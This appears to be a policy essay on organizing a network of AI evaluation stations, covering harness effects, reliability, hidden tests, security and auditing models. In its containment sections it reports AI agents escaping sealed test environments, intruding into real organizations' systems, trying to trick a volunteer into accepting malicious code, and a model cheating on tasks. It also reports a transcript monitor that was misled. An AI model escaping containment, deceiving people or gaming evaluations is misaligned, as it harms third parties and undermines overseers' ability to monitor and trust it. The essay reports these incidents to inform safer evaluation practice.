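The hacking tests are better evidence for the critic. British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models under the same basic settings, then varied them one at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt had no significant effect. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. More randomness lowered only one model's performance. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, while UK AISI's summary names Model F, so one of the two sources has probably swapped the labels.

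These were small changes to one harness, and because the testers used only two models, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Laboratories that build their own harnesses would differ in many settings at once.

### How far scores move with the harness

Replacing the whole harness can change a score a lot. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks with a standard harness and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects this and other cases, including a 15-point difference for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking on a related benchmark. According to the paper, researchers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as real advances. The paper argues for a disclosure rule, so its examples may show larger differences than is typical.

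Changing the harness alters the ranking only if the harness and model interact, meaning that the new harness suits some models better than others. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides scores on medical tasks into parts for the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs, much as the wheat statisticians divide yields.

In one small test, model rankings changed with the harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gave three models the same 15 customer service tasks under four versions of a harness. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku under one version, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet under another, and came last under a third. But with only 15 tasks, each success adds almost 7 percentage points to a model's score, so some of these changes were probably luck.

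*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times as wide as the gap between the best and worst harnesses. The calculation assumed that each harness shifts every model's score by the same amount, so it shows that the choice of harness matters less than the choice of model on average, but it can't show whether a particular harness favors a particular model.

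*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) raises a better objection, that much of what looks like a harness effect may be chance. On one set of hard tasks, replacing the harness changed a median of 13 percent of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness. Some effects were still too large to dismiss. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one harness led another by 14 points over two runs, and which harness did better depended on the model.

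The most useful study for a testing network is *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed more than 30,000 attempts on 22 benchmarks. It measured reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that differences in scores reflect only the differences the reader wants to know about. On nine of the benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems (a model together with its harness), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models alone.

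Adding tasks would do little to make model rankings more reliable. Across the nine benchmarks, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark was run with only two or three harnesses.

Whether a buyer needs a network depends on whether it needs a ranking of systems or of models. A hospital that buys a finished product gets the model and the harness together, so one careful laboratory could rank the products on offer. A company that plans to build its own software around a model needs to know how the model performs with other harnesses, and a single laboratory with one harness can't measure that.

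Hardy and colleagues also found that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75. Testing AI on new kinds of tasks therefore has some of the same benefit as testing wheat in new fields. This supports the critic, because one laboratory could run all nine benchmarks.

It is unclear whether harness effects will fade as models improve. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models with seven harnesses on 274 tasks. On one measure of success, the better models' scores varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73). When only full credit counted, the correlation between model performance and variation was slightly positive, at 0.16.

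The choice of grader can favor a model too. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used AI graders from four companies and found that a model's odds of getting credit were about 40 percent higher when the grader came from the model's developer. Leaving out those graders changed the models' ranking. A laboratory that graded everything with one company's model could easily favor that company's products without meaning to.

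### Eight laboratories or a thousand runs

An invented example shows how much several laboratories could help. Suppose each laboratory tests both of the models that a buyer wants to compare. The models' scores vary by a standard deviation of 3 points from run to run, where a run is one pass through all the tasks. They also vary by a standard deviation of 4 points because each laboratory's methods suit some models better than others. The formula for variety trials then gives these least significant differences, with laboratories in place of sites:

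| Laboratories | Runs of each model per laboratory | Total runs of each model | Least significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 4.1 |

For one laboratory with ten runs, the calculation is 2 × √(2 × (16 + 9/10)), or 11.6. The 16 is the square of 4, and more runs can't reduce it. A laboratory that ran each model a thousand times would have very precise scores, but it still couldn't tell whether an 8-point lead came from a real difference between the models or from its own methods. Eight laboratories running each model once would do much better, with less than a hundredth of the computing.

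The figure of 4 points is an assumption. The three institutes' reading scores in 2024 had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, but that number includes any effects that would have been the same for every model. If the true figure were 1 point, one laboratory with ten runs could detect a difference of 3.9 points, and there would be little reason to pay for seven more laboratories.

The eight laboratories also have to represent the ways people might use the models, just as trial fields have to represent farms. Eight universities that all copied their methods from the same manual would be a poor sample, even if they were a thousand miles apart, and a worse one than two teams in the same building that wrote their harnesses independently.

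### One harness for every station

The critic's cheaper solution is to give every station the same harness. If the 4 points came entirely from differences between harnesses, they would disappear. The network would also pay for one piece of software instead of eight. The International Network's guidance recommends shared testing software, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, because teams that write everything themselves make more mistakes. The 2024 mathematics test also shows that laboratories can remove most of a difference once they know its cause.

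Stations that use a common harness share its errors. In one study cited by *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a harness scored 19.1 percent when the researchers connected it to the benchmark with minimal software, and 73.4 percent with the full connection. If every station had used the minimal connection, all would have reported about 19 percent, and their agreement would have made the mistake look like a reliable result.

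Official software can be faulty too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* relays a report that one official agent for the benchmark τ-bench came with worked examples that overlapped with the test, so a laboratory that used it would have given the model some of the answers. In the hacking tests of July 2025, the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but the faults may have lowered their scores.

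In the invented example, eight stations that each did ten runs with the same harness would report a least significant difference of only 0.9 points. That figure could mislead a buyer who planned to use a different harness. The right figure for that buyer would still be about 11.4 points, because the stations would have tried only one harness.

A network could get most of the benefit of both approaches by having every station use the common harness for the main table and also run every model once with a harness of its own. Judging by the table of invented results, eight such runs would be enough to detect differences of about 5 points. If a model led under the common harness but fell behind under most of the others, its lead would depend on the choice of harness. The extra runs would take little computing, but eight teams would have to build and maintain their own harnesses.

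Under the International Network's guidance, laboratories comparing models should always grade answers by the same rules, but may adapt the prompts if they want each model's best performance. The stations could therefore share a grading guide and still have people at several stations check a sample of the AI grader's grades.

### Reference models and shared test items

Wheat trials use checks to allow for differences between fields. A fixed reference model could do the same in an AI network. It would have to be an open model, so that every station could keep an identical copy that no developer could update or withdraw. If one station scored the reference at 50 and another at 57, a reader could subtract 7 points from the second station's other results before comparing them with the first station's.

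The correction works only if whatever raised the reference model's score raised every other model's score equally. If the reference came from Meta, a harness that happened to suit Google's models would go unnoticed. Using two or three references from different developers would reduce this risk, though none would be a frontier model for long.

A reference model doesn't age as a wheat check does, but the tests get harder. If the reference fails nearly every task, its score will be close to zero everywhere and won't help distinguish good stations from careless ones. The network would then need a newer reference, and should run it alongside the old one for a while, as German trials do with their checks.

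Shared test items would help find stations that had made mistakes. Each month, the coordinating office could send every station the same 50 questions, with the common harness and the reference model, and look for a station whose results were far from the others. The 2024 mathematics test did something similar and exposed Singapore's problem. A laboratory working alone could compare its score with the developer's published one, as the International Network's guidance recommends. This helps find bugs, but it makes the developer's own result the standard.

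Stations should compare individual answers as well as total scores. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the scores for each question with the official records. On one benchmark, the official test and the rerun had drawn different questions even though both followed the same procedure. In other cases, answers were empty or cut short. Two laboratories could report similar totals despite problems like these.

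Such checks need good records, which are scarce. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 5,079 results from eight organizations on MMLU-Pro, a popular knowledge benchmark, and found that 98 percent lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. A public network could fix this fairly easily by refusing to publish any result without its settings.

An unusual result can be valid, though. On the 2024 reading test, the American score was well above the other two because the American team had worked harder on its prompts. That score would have been the most informative of the three if the aim had been to measure Llama's best performance. A coordinator should therefore investigate an unusual result before asking the station to change it.

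### Tests that nobody can study in advance

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so a model's training data may already include the questions in a public test. The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, started a program that does this.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a program in which anyone with suitable data can offer a hidden dataset and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on the data in a closed environment. NIST plans to publish each model's name and score, with a measure of uncertainty. CAISI has stopped publishing reports, so the program could become the federal government's main public source of AI test results.

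The program is still very small. It began with results from one model on three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* reported that the first set of evaluations would start in August. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that a model's performance on these tasks may not carry over to other tasks. Developers can also decline to take part, as seed companies did in the canola trials.

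Secrecy makes the results harder to check, because outside scientists can't rerun a hidden test or spot errors in its answer key. NIST also runs every test itself, so any quirk in its methods affects every score. AISI reports that even Canada's institute, which favored openness, accepted that evaluators may withhold some test data, partly to keep it out of training.

A network could check a result without making the test questions public if one station wrote the questions and a second station ran them independently. Because a leak becomes more likely as more stations have the questions, each set could go to just two or three stations, and the network could publish it once it was no longer in use. Stations would run the reference model on both the old and the new questions so that readers could tell whether the test had become harder.

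Hidden questions don't stay completely hidden if the model runs on its developer's computers, because the station has to send them there. The developer could promise in the access agreement not to keep the questions, but the station would have trouble checking. NIST's closed environment avoids the problem only if the developer hands over the model, and many frontier developers may refuse.

### Languages, professions and public services

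Local knowledge is the best argument for putting stations in different places. In the February 2025 exercise, one prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether a model would help someone break copyright. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016, so the request was harmless. Graders in Kenya noticed that the AI grader had failed to recognize an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal.

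The gap between models also depends on the language. Vij and colleagues found the two models up to 31 percentage points apart on some kinds of harm in Kiswahili, much further than in other languages. A separate red-teaming exercise led by Singapore found that social and economic biases were especially prominent in languages other than English, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore launches new AI safety initiatives* (2025).

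A ranking from one language can still hold in others. In the fraud and data-leak tests of July 2025, the same model did better in all nine languages, although its lead varied. A buyer could have learned from the English test which of the two models was safer, but not whether either was safe enough for Telugu speakers.

American states have less linguistic variety than the members of the International Network, but their laws and public services differ. A station in Nebraska could test whether a model correctly explains who qualifies for the state's benefits, and have the caseworkers who handle the claims grade the answers. A university hospital could do the same with discharge instructions. A draft NIST released in August 2026 gives organizations a method for building tests around their own needs, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Stations could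 help smaller employers and public agencies that don't have the staff to build such tests themselves.

But local knowledge doesn't necessarily require local laboratories. In February 2025 Singapore ran most of the tests, while the other countries mainly contributed translations and graders. A national institute could hire graders in every state and run all the models from one building. Australia mixed the two approaches in the July exercise, because its government drew on researchers at a national science agency, a university and several smaller organizations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

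A national institute would probably be cheaper than a network of stations when a test only needs someone to translate a prompt or grade an answer. A station's main advantage is that it could decide what to test. An extension agent in Nebraska who is asked about irrigation permits every week would think to test a model on them, which staff in Washington might never do.

Local tests could also make a station easier to fund, because no other state is likely to test whether a model gives Nebraskans correct answers about their benefits.

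## Tests limited by secrecy, containment and speed

A station that checks what a model tells Nebraskans about their benefits needs a paid account and someone who knows the rules. Testing whether an unreleased model can break into a company's network would require the developer's consent, an isolated set of computers and people to watch them. Seed trials vary much less in what they require, because a station with a suitable field can grow almost any variety it can get.

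### What different tests require

| Requirement | Example | Could many stations do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public access only | Checking a model's medical summaries through a paid account | Yes |
| Early access to an unreleased model | Measuring its programming ability before release | A few, if the developer agrees |
| Weights or internal records | Reading a developer's transcripts of past tests | One or two at a time |
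| Classified knowledge | Judging whether a model's advice would help a weapons program | Only those with cleared staff and secure rooms |
| Sealed computing | Letting an AI agent attack a simulated company | Some, at considerable expense |

A single test can have several of these requirements. A hacking test on an unreleased model needs early access and sealed computing, and the NSA's version also needs classified knowledge.

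Public access includes models whose weights anyone can download. CAISSI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026, and a university with enough computing power could have tested it too. NIST's news page also has an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, so CAISSI's pause in public reports seems to have had exceptions.

Early access usually comes with conditions. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it access to the finished model, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) published its findings after OpenAI's legal and communications staff had approved the text. Their review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. A developer could offer ten stations the same access, but it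 would have to support and trust ten groups of people.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access by how much of the model a tester can see. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access lets the tester see all of the model's internal calculations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data and the developer's own test results, and describes all access beyond black-box as highly limited.

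METR received an unusual amount of outside-the-box access in September 2026, when it agreed to investigate incidents in Anthropic's hacking tests. Anthropic promised METR a wide range of transcripts for an initial eight weeks and allowed employees to tell it confidential information. It would be impractical for ten stations to all interview the same employees.

### Secrets at ten sites

Wheat trials need little secrecy. Nebraska labels its plots and invites farmers to walk around them, and data stolen early would show only which wheat had done well. Tests of an AI model's hacking or biological abilities are more sensitive because they can produce a working method of attack, or a list of questions that still get past the model's safeguards. The testers may also have passwords for a version without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use it to help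 carry out a cyberattack.

In March 2026, attackers stole a credential that a METR researcher had kept on a personal machine. They used it for three weeks and ran up about $600,000 worth of model use, according to METR (2026). The credential gave access only to public models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily, and because the developer supplied the credits for free, so it received no bill.

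A different campaign against METR began in May. A tip-off suggested that the attackers wanted money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that included some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR saw no sign that the attackers had read any private data. It has since hired a security lead and bought more help from outside consultants.

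METR is a specialist organization that had already invested in security. A university station would probably be easier to break into, and a network would have ten of them. If each site has a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in any year, and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 10 percent with two sites and 40 percent with ten.

The damage from a breach depends on what each site holds. If all ten sites held the same dangerous test questions, a thief could get them all by breaking into the least secure one. If each held a different tenth, breaches would still be more frequent than at a single site, but a thief would get at most a tenth of the questions from each one.

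### Models that reached real systems

OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI's first disclosure, on July 21, led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises built by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither company had noticed. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations,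 and neither had detected the intrusion.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After a longer investigation, it now concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to finish their task.

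The UK AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. This activity began on Saturday, July 25. AISI's security team noticed it the following Tuesday and stopped the tests within about an hour. The team was relying on general monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the runs as they happened.

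Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Keep the test off the internet by default, and check the seal before each evaluation.
- Let the model look for weaknesses in the seal first, under close human supervision.
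- Make sure the task has a solution, because agents may look elsewhere when it doesn't.
- Tell the model which systems are off limits.
- Monitor every run live and stop it if the model breaks the rules.

These are reasonable demands, but they would be a burden for a station with 12 people. Adding two security specialists at $300,000 each to ten stations would add $6 million a year to the illustrative budget. Even they could not watch everything, since the runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Automatic monitors would help, but some could miss incidents. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, the live monitors reliably caught the behavior. One that read transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

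An accident at one station could also stop work at the others. Anthropic paused all outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents and resumed them only once the new rules were in place.

Using fewer sites doesn't remove the danger, though. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by the same contractor, which The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats as a supply-chain problem. If ten stations copied one faulty environment, all ten would have the same fault. It would be better for two or three well-guarded stations to run the hacking tests and inspect each other's set-ups.

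### Testing time and product life

Official soybean trials in Austria and France can take two years, and American soybean varieties last about seven years on the market. AI models are replaced much faster. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, and about ten weeks later, on September 3, OpenAI began to release the successor, GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). That interval gives a rough idea of how long a model stays current. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 after 59 days.

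Outside testers may have very little of that time before release. Charnock and colleagues report that they got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

| Product | Testing before release | Time until replaced | Testing as a share of that time |
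|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean variety | 2 years | about 7 years | 29% |
| AI model, one week of access | 1 week | about 10 weeks | 10% |
| AI model, European minimum | 4 weeks | about 10 weeks | 40% |

By this measure, the European minimum is more generous than a soybean trial. But four weeks is a short time to write a new test, find its faults and run it again. Charnock and colleagues add that the developer may still be changing the model during those weeks.

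Without early access, a network would have even less time. Suppose its stations began on release day, tested for four weeks and spent two more checking the results. If the next model arrived ten weeks after the first, buyers would have had the table for only four weeks. It would stay useful for longer if the developer kept selling the old model, as many do.

Tests can also become out of date. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

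OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released only in March, and 100 percent on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. Such tests can still identify a weak model, but they can't show which of two strong models is better when both score near the maximum.

### Findings that last longer than a model

Rankings go out of date fastest, because one new model can change them. Some findings about behavior seem to last longer. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent. A station that had published the 80 percent figure would have needed to correct it, but its warning about reckless behavior in hacking exercises would still have been right.

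Anthropic is cautious about these rates, partly because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The rates may not predict what these models would do to a real company.

Findings about a developer's habits may also remain valid after a new release. METR thought it a good sign that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior and reported it to METR. The monitoring that caught it could stay in use for several generations of models. METR also warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them, so a station should not treat a good record as permanent.

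Lessons about the tests themselves can last too. A station that finds an impossible task or a gap in its containment can fix it before the next model arrives. A slow network could therefore build up reliable methods even if it published few timely rankings.

### Too few people to run the tests

The illustrative network would employ 135 people, including the coordinating office. In 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 of its product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. A single developer could therefore move more specialists to an urgent problem than the whole network would employ.

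CAISSI has six teams, covering subjects such as hacking, chemistry and biology, and AI agents. None of them was hiring when NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* was last updated, on September 30, 2026. This probably reflects its budget more than a lack of applicants, but the pool is also limited because staff must be US citizens and generally work in person, in Washington or San Francisco. A network that required citizenship at every station would exclude many university researchers.

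Pay makes recruitment harder. Most new AI PhDs already go straight to the private sector, as Hatheway noted. Every extra $100,000 a year that the network spent per employee to compete with developers would add $13.5 million to its annual budget.

The shortage matters less for tests that need only public access. A university already employs doctors, lawyers and agronomists who can judge a model's answers in their own fields without knowing how to contain an AI agent.

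### Sharing a protected site

The stations could write the tests and send them to one protected site, perhaps one of the federally funded research centers that Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed. Only that site would need to hold the secrets and have guards, cleared staff and live monitoring.

The site would still have to trust the developer with the questions, or the developer would have to trust the site with the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a way to reduce both problems with a secure enclave. This is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so that even the company running the machine can't read it. The test works as follows:

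1. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. The developer and the tester each check the fingerprint.
3. The developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code, parts of which may stay hidden.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results they agreed to share.

In a pilot published in November 2026, Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the nonprofit AVERI tested it with questions no model had seen before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of secret prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Trask and colleagues found that drafting legal agreements and reviewing code had replaced computing as the main obstacle. A network could do much of the legal work once for all ten stations.

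The pilot still required trust. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against them. Google was both the cloud company and the model's developer in this case, and its services also verified the fingerprint. Some of its code was proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect everything. A cloud company with no stake in the result would be a better host.

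The model was also small enough to run on a single chip, while frontier models need many. According to NIST's *Announcement*, CAISI, as it was then called, signed an agreement with OpenMined, which makes the pilot's software, to research secure evaluations. Enclaves protect secrets, but a hacking test also has to keep the agent from escaping, which the pilot did not test.

### Specialist stations and testing after release

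Stations could also specialize, as the Uniform Soybean Tests do when they send every line to Missouri for nematode testing. One pair of stations could handle hacking and another pair biology, while the other six did work that needed only public access. Each dangerous set of questions would then be in two places instead of ten. Pairs cost more than single stations, but they give the network a second result to compare with the first and make it harder to suppress a finding.

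Testing can continue after a model is released. CAISI's agreements with developers allow this, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. Many stations could take part at this stage and repeat their tests whenever the developer changed the model. If they found a dangerous ability, the developer could still add safeguards or withdraw the model from its service. But it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, so for open models the few stations with early access would have to run the most urgent tests before release.

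## A network compared with a national institute and with private auditors

Only a few stations in a network could run the most dangerous tests, so a skeptic might ask why the public should pay for the others. A single national laboratory could do both the secret and the public work, and private auditors could do much of it at the developers' expense.

### One national laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* is the most developed American plan for a national body. It proposes a laboratory (NAIL) that the Commerce Department would sponsor as a federally funded research and development center. An outside organization runs such a center for a government agency under a long-term agreement, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA.

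The plan's best argument is about hiring. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. NAIL could pay more than a government office and "recruit competitively from the same pools as industry". It would also let researchers publish. According to the plan, many top industry researchers have sought university posts at much lower salaries to get more freedom. This suggests that stations at universities could also attract some of them.

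NAIL could start with dozens of researchers and a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the plan cites Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person, which also has to cover computers and offices, so it is probably too low for AI specialists. At the $300,000 per person assumed for the illustrative network, 700 people would cost $210 million.

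A national laboratory would be better than a network at tests that need guards and live monitoring, because even 100 people in one building could cover every shift.

NAIL's main weakness is its sponsor. Under the plan, NAIL would support American exports and promote the adoption of American AI abroad, as well as test models. It would therefore be judging products that its sponsor wanted to sell, and foreign buyers in particular might doubt a report that ranked an American model above a Chinese one.

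The plan responds that these centers can give objective analysis because they are independent of commercial interests. It also cites experts who think the best sponsors set "the what" and let the laboratory decide "the how". This arrangement would protect the laboratory's control over its methods but not its right to publish, and the same department's testing center has already paused its public reports. The plan acknowledges complaints that the Energy Department micromanaged its centers, and that some centers drifted beyond their original missions.

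Another option in the plan is to expand the department's existing testing center, then named CAISI. That would be quicker, because the center already has staff and agreements with developers, but it would remain under federal hiring rules. The UK AISI shows that a government tester can be much better funded. A new federally funded research center takes about 18 months to set up after the first announcement, and a network of new stations would hardly be faster. If developers kept replacing their models every ten weeks or so, they would release seven or eight more generations while the government was choosing an operator for the center.

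### Auditors that developers pay

*Frontier AI Auditing* makes the fullest case for private auditors. They would examine the whole company as well as its models, including how it guards model weights, uses unreleased models and makes safety decisions. People who test crop varieties don't need to check a seed company's warehouse security, but AI auditors have reason to check how weights are guarded, because someone who steals them could remove the model's safeguards. Private firms and nonprofits would do this work, partly to "avoid relying entirely on governments to have the technical expertise, capacity, and agility".

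The paper sets out four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. The second gives auditors more confidential information, so they rely less on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. So even supporters of auditing don't promise that an auditor today would catch a developer determined to deceive it. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, which gives them an interest in the field's growth but also firsthand knowledge of its limits.

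The obvious weakness of private auditing is that the company pays its own auditor. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting. If an auditor had upset Enron, the firm could have lost both contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation, modeled on the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. But the paper reports that this board has repeatedly found careless work and box-ticking at those firms, so inspecting the auditors helps but doesn't solve the problem.

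In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

Boeing's history shows how hard it can be for employees to inspect their own company. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees act on its behalf, and Boeing eventually certified 96 percent of the parts for its 737 MAX itself. Two crashes of that aircraft killed 346 people. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that 39 percent of respondents in internal surveys described "undue pressure" from management. Accenture's evaluators, by contrast, would not be Anthropic employees, though Anthropic would be Accenture's client.

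The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, says developers should not own or govern the organizations that evaluate them, or do other significant business with them. It also says evaluators should refuse any payment that depends on their findings. These conditions would still let a developer choose and pay its evaluator.

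In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the Forum's separate, longer standard for independence. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also thinks the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of losing access to the next model.

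Some of these criticisms would apply to public stations too. A university scientist who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to go easy on its models, even if the state of Iowa pays his salary. A network would need rules about job offers and how soon its staff could join a developer whose models they had tested.

### Assigning the auditor

Garcia and Siegel Singh's plan for the Federation of American Scientists keeps private auditors but takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. It would work like this:

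1. The federal government creates a clearinghouse to oversee auditing firms.
2. Firms apply for accreditation and have to meet minimum standards.
3. Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited firms and help new ones enter the market.
4. The clearinghouse assigns an accredited firm to each audit.

Suppose only one of five accredited firms would approve a certain weak safeguard. A developer that could choose its auditor would look for that firm. If the clearinghouse assigned firms at random, the developer would have a one-in-five chance of getting it. The firm would also gain no extra business by being lenient, so the other four would have less reason to copy it.

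But developers have to opt in. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out, as seed companies did when they withdrew from the canola trials. One that received a bad report might leave and stop paying its fees. The clearinghouse would work better alongside a law that made audits compulsory, because a developer could not then legally refuse a particular auditor.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a similar arrangement run by a nonprofit. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. If each developer contributed 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would pay about $10 million to $50 million each at 2025 levels. Six contributions of $10 million would slightly exceed the cost of the illustrative network's basic version.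 The fund could presumably pay public stations too, though Koivula and Tlaie don't propose this. Under their plan, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would recruit the first members and provide the first money, so the fund would need firm rules to keep its founders from steering it.

### Boiler inspectors and AI inspectors

Koivula and Tlaie take the German TÜV organizations as their model. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then formed an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV. TÜV organizations now inspect products such as cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie want to "create trusted third-party institutions before the first disaster forces our hand".

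This history supports private inspection, but two features of it are missing from AI. One is the inspecting body's financial stake. The first association insured the boilers it inspected, so it stood to lose money if an inspector passed a bad one, while an AI auditor usually has no such stake. Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers will offer lower premiums to developers that pass an assessment, but concede that this is harder for AI than for cars because AI's risks could be global.

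The boiler inspector also knew what to look for. Koivula and Tlaie write that a qualified technician could have found the fault at the brewery. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what they should, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. An accredited inspector using a poor test could certify a dangerous model. Public stations would have the same difficulty, but they could publish their methods so that other scientists could find the mistakes.

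### What the laws require

Most American laws on frontier models still rely on developers to assess their own risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act generally require developers to do this and to disclose how they manage those risks, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits.

| Measure | Must a developer have an outside audit? | What it provides |
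|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Disclosures by the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Disclosures by the developer |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | A published summary and redacted report |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Standards for auditors, and a state registry by 2029 |
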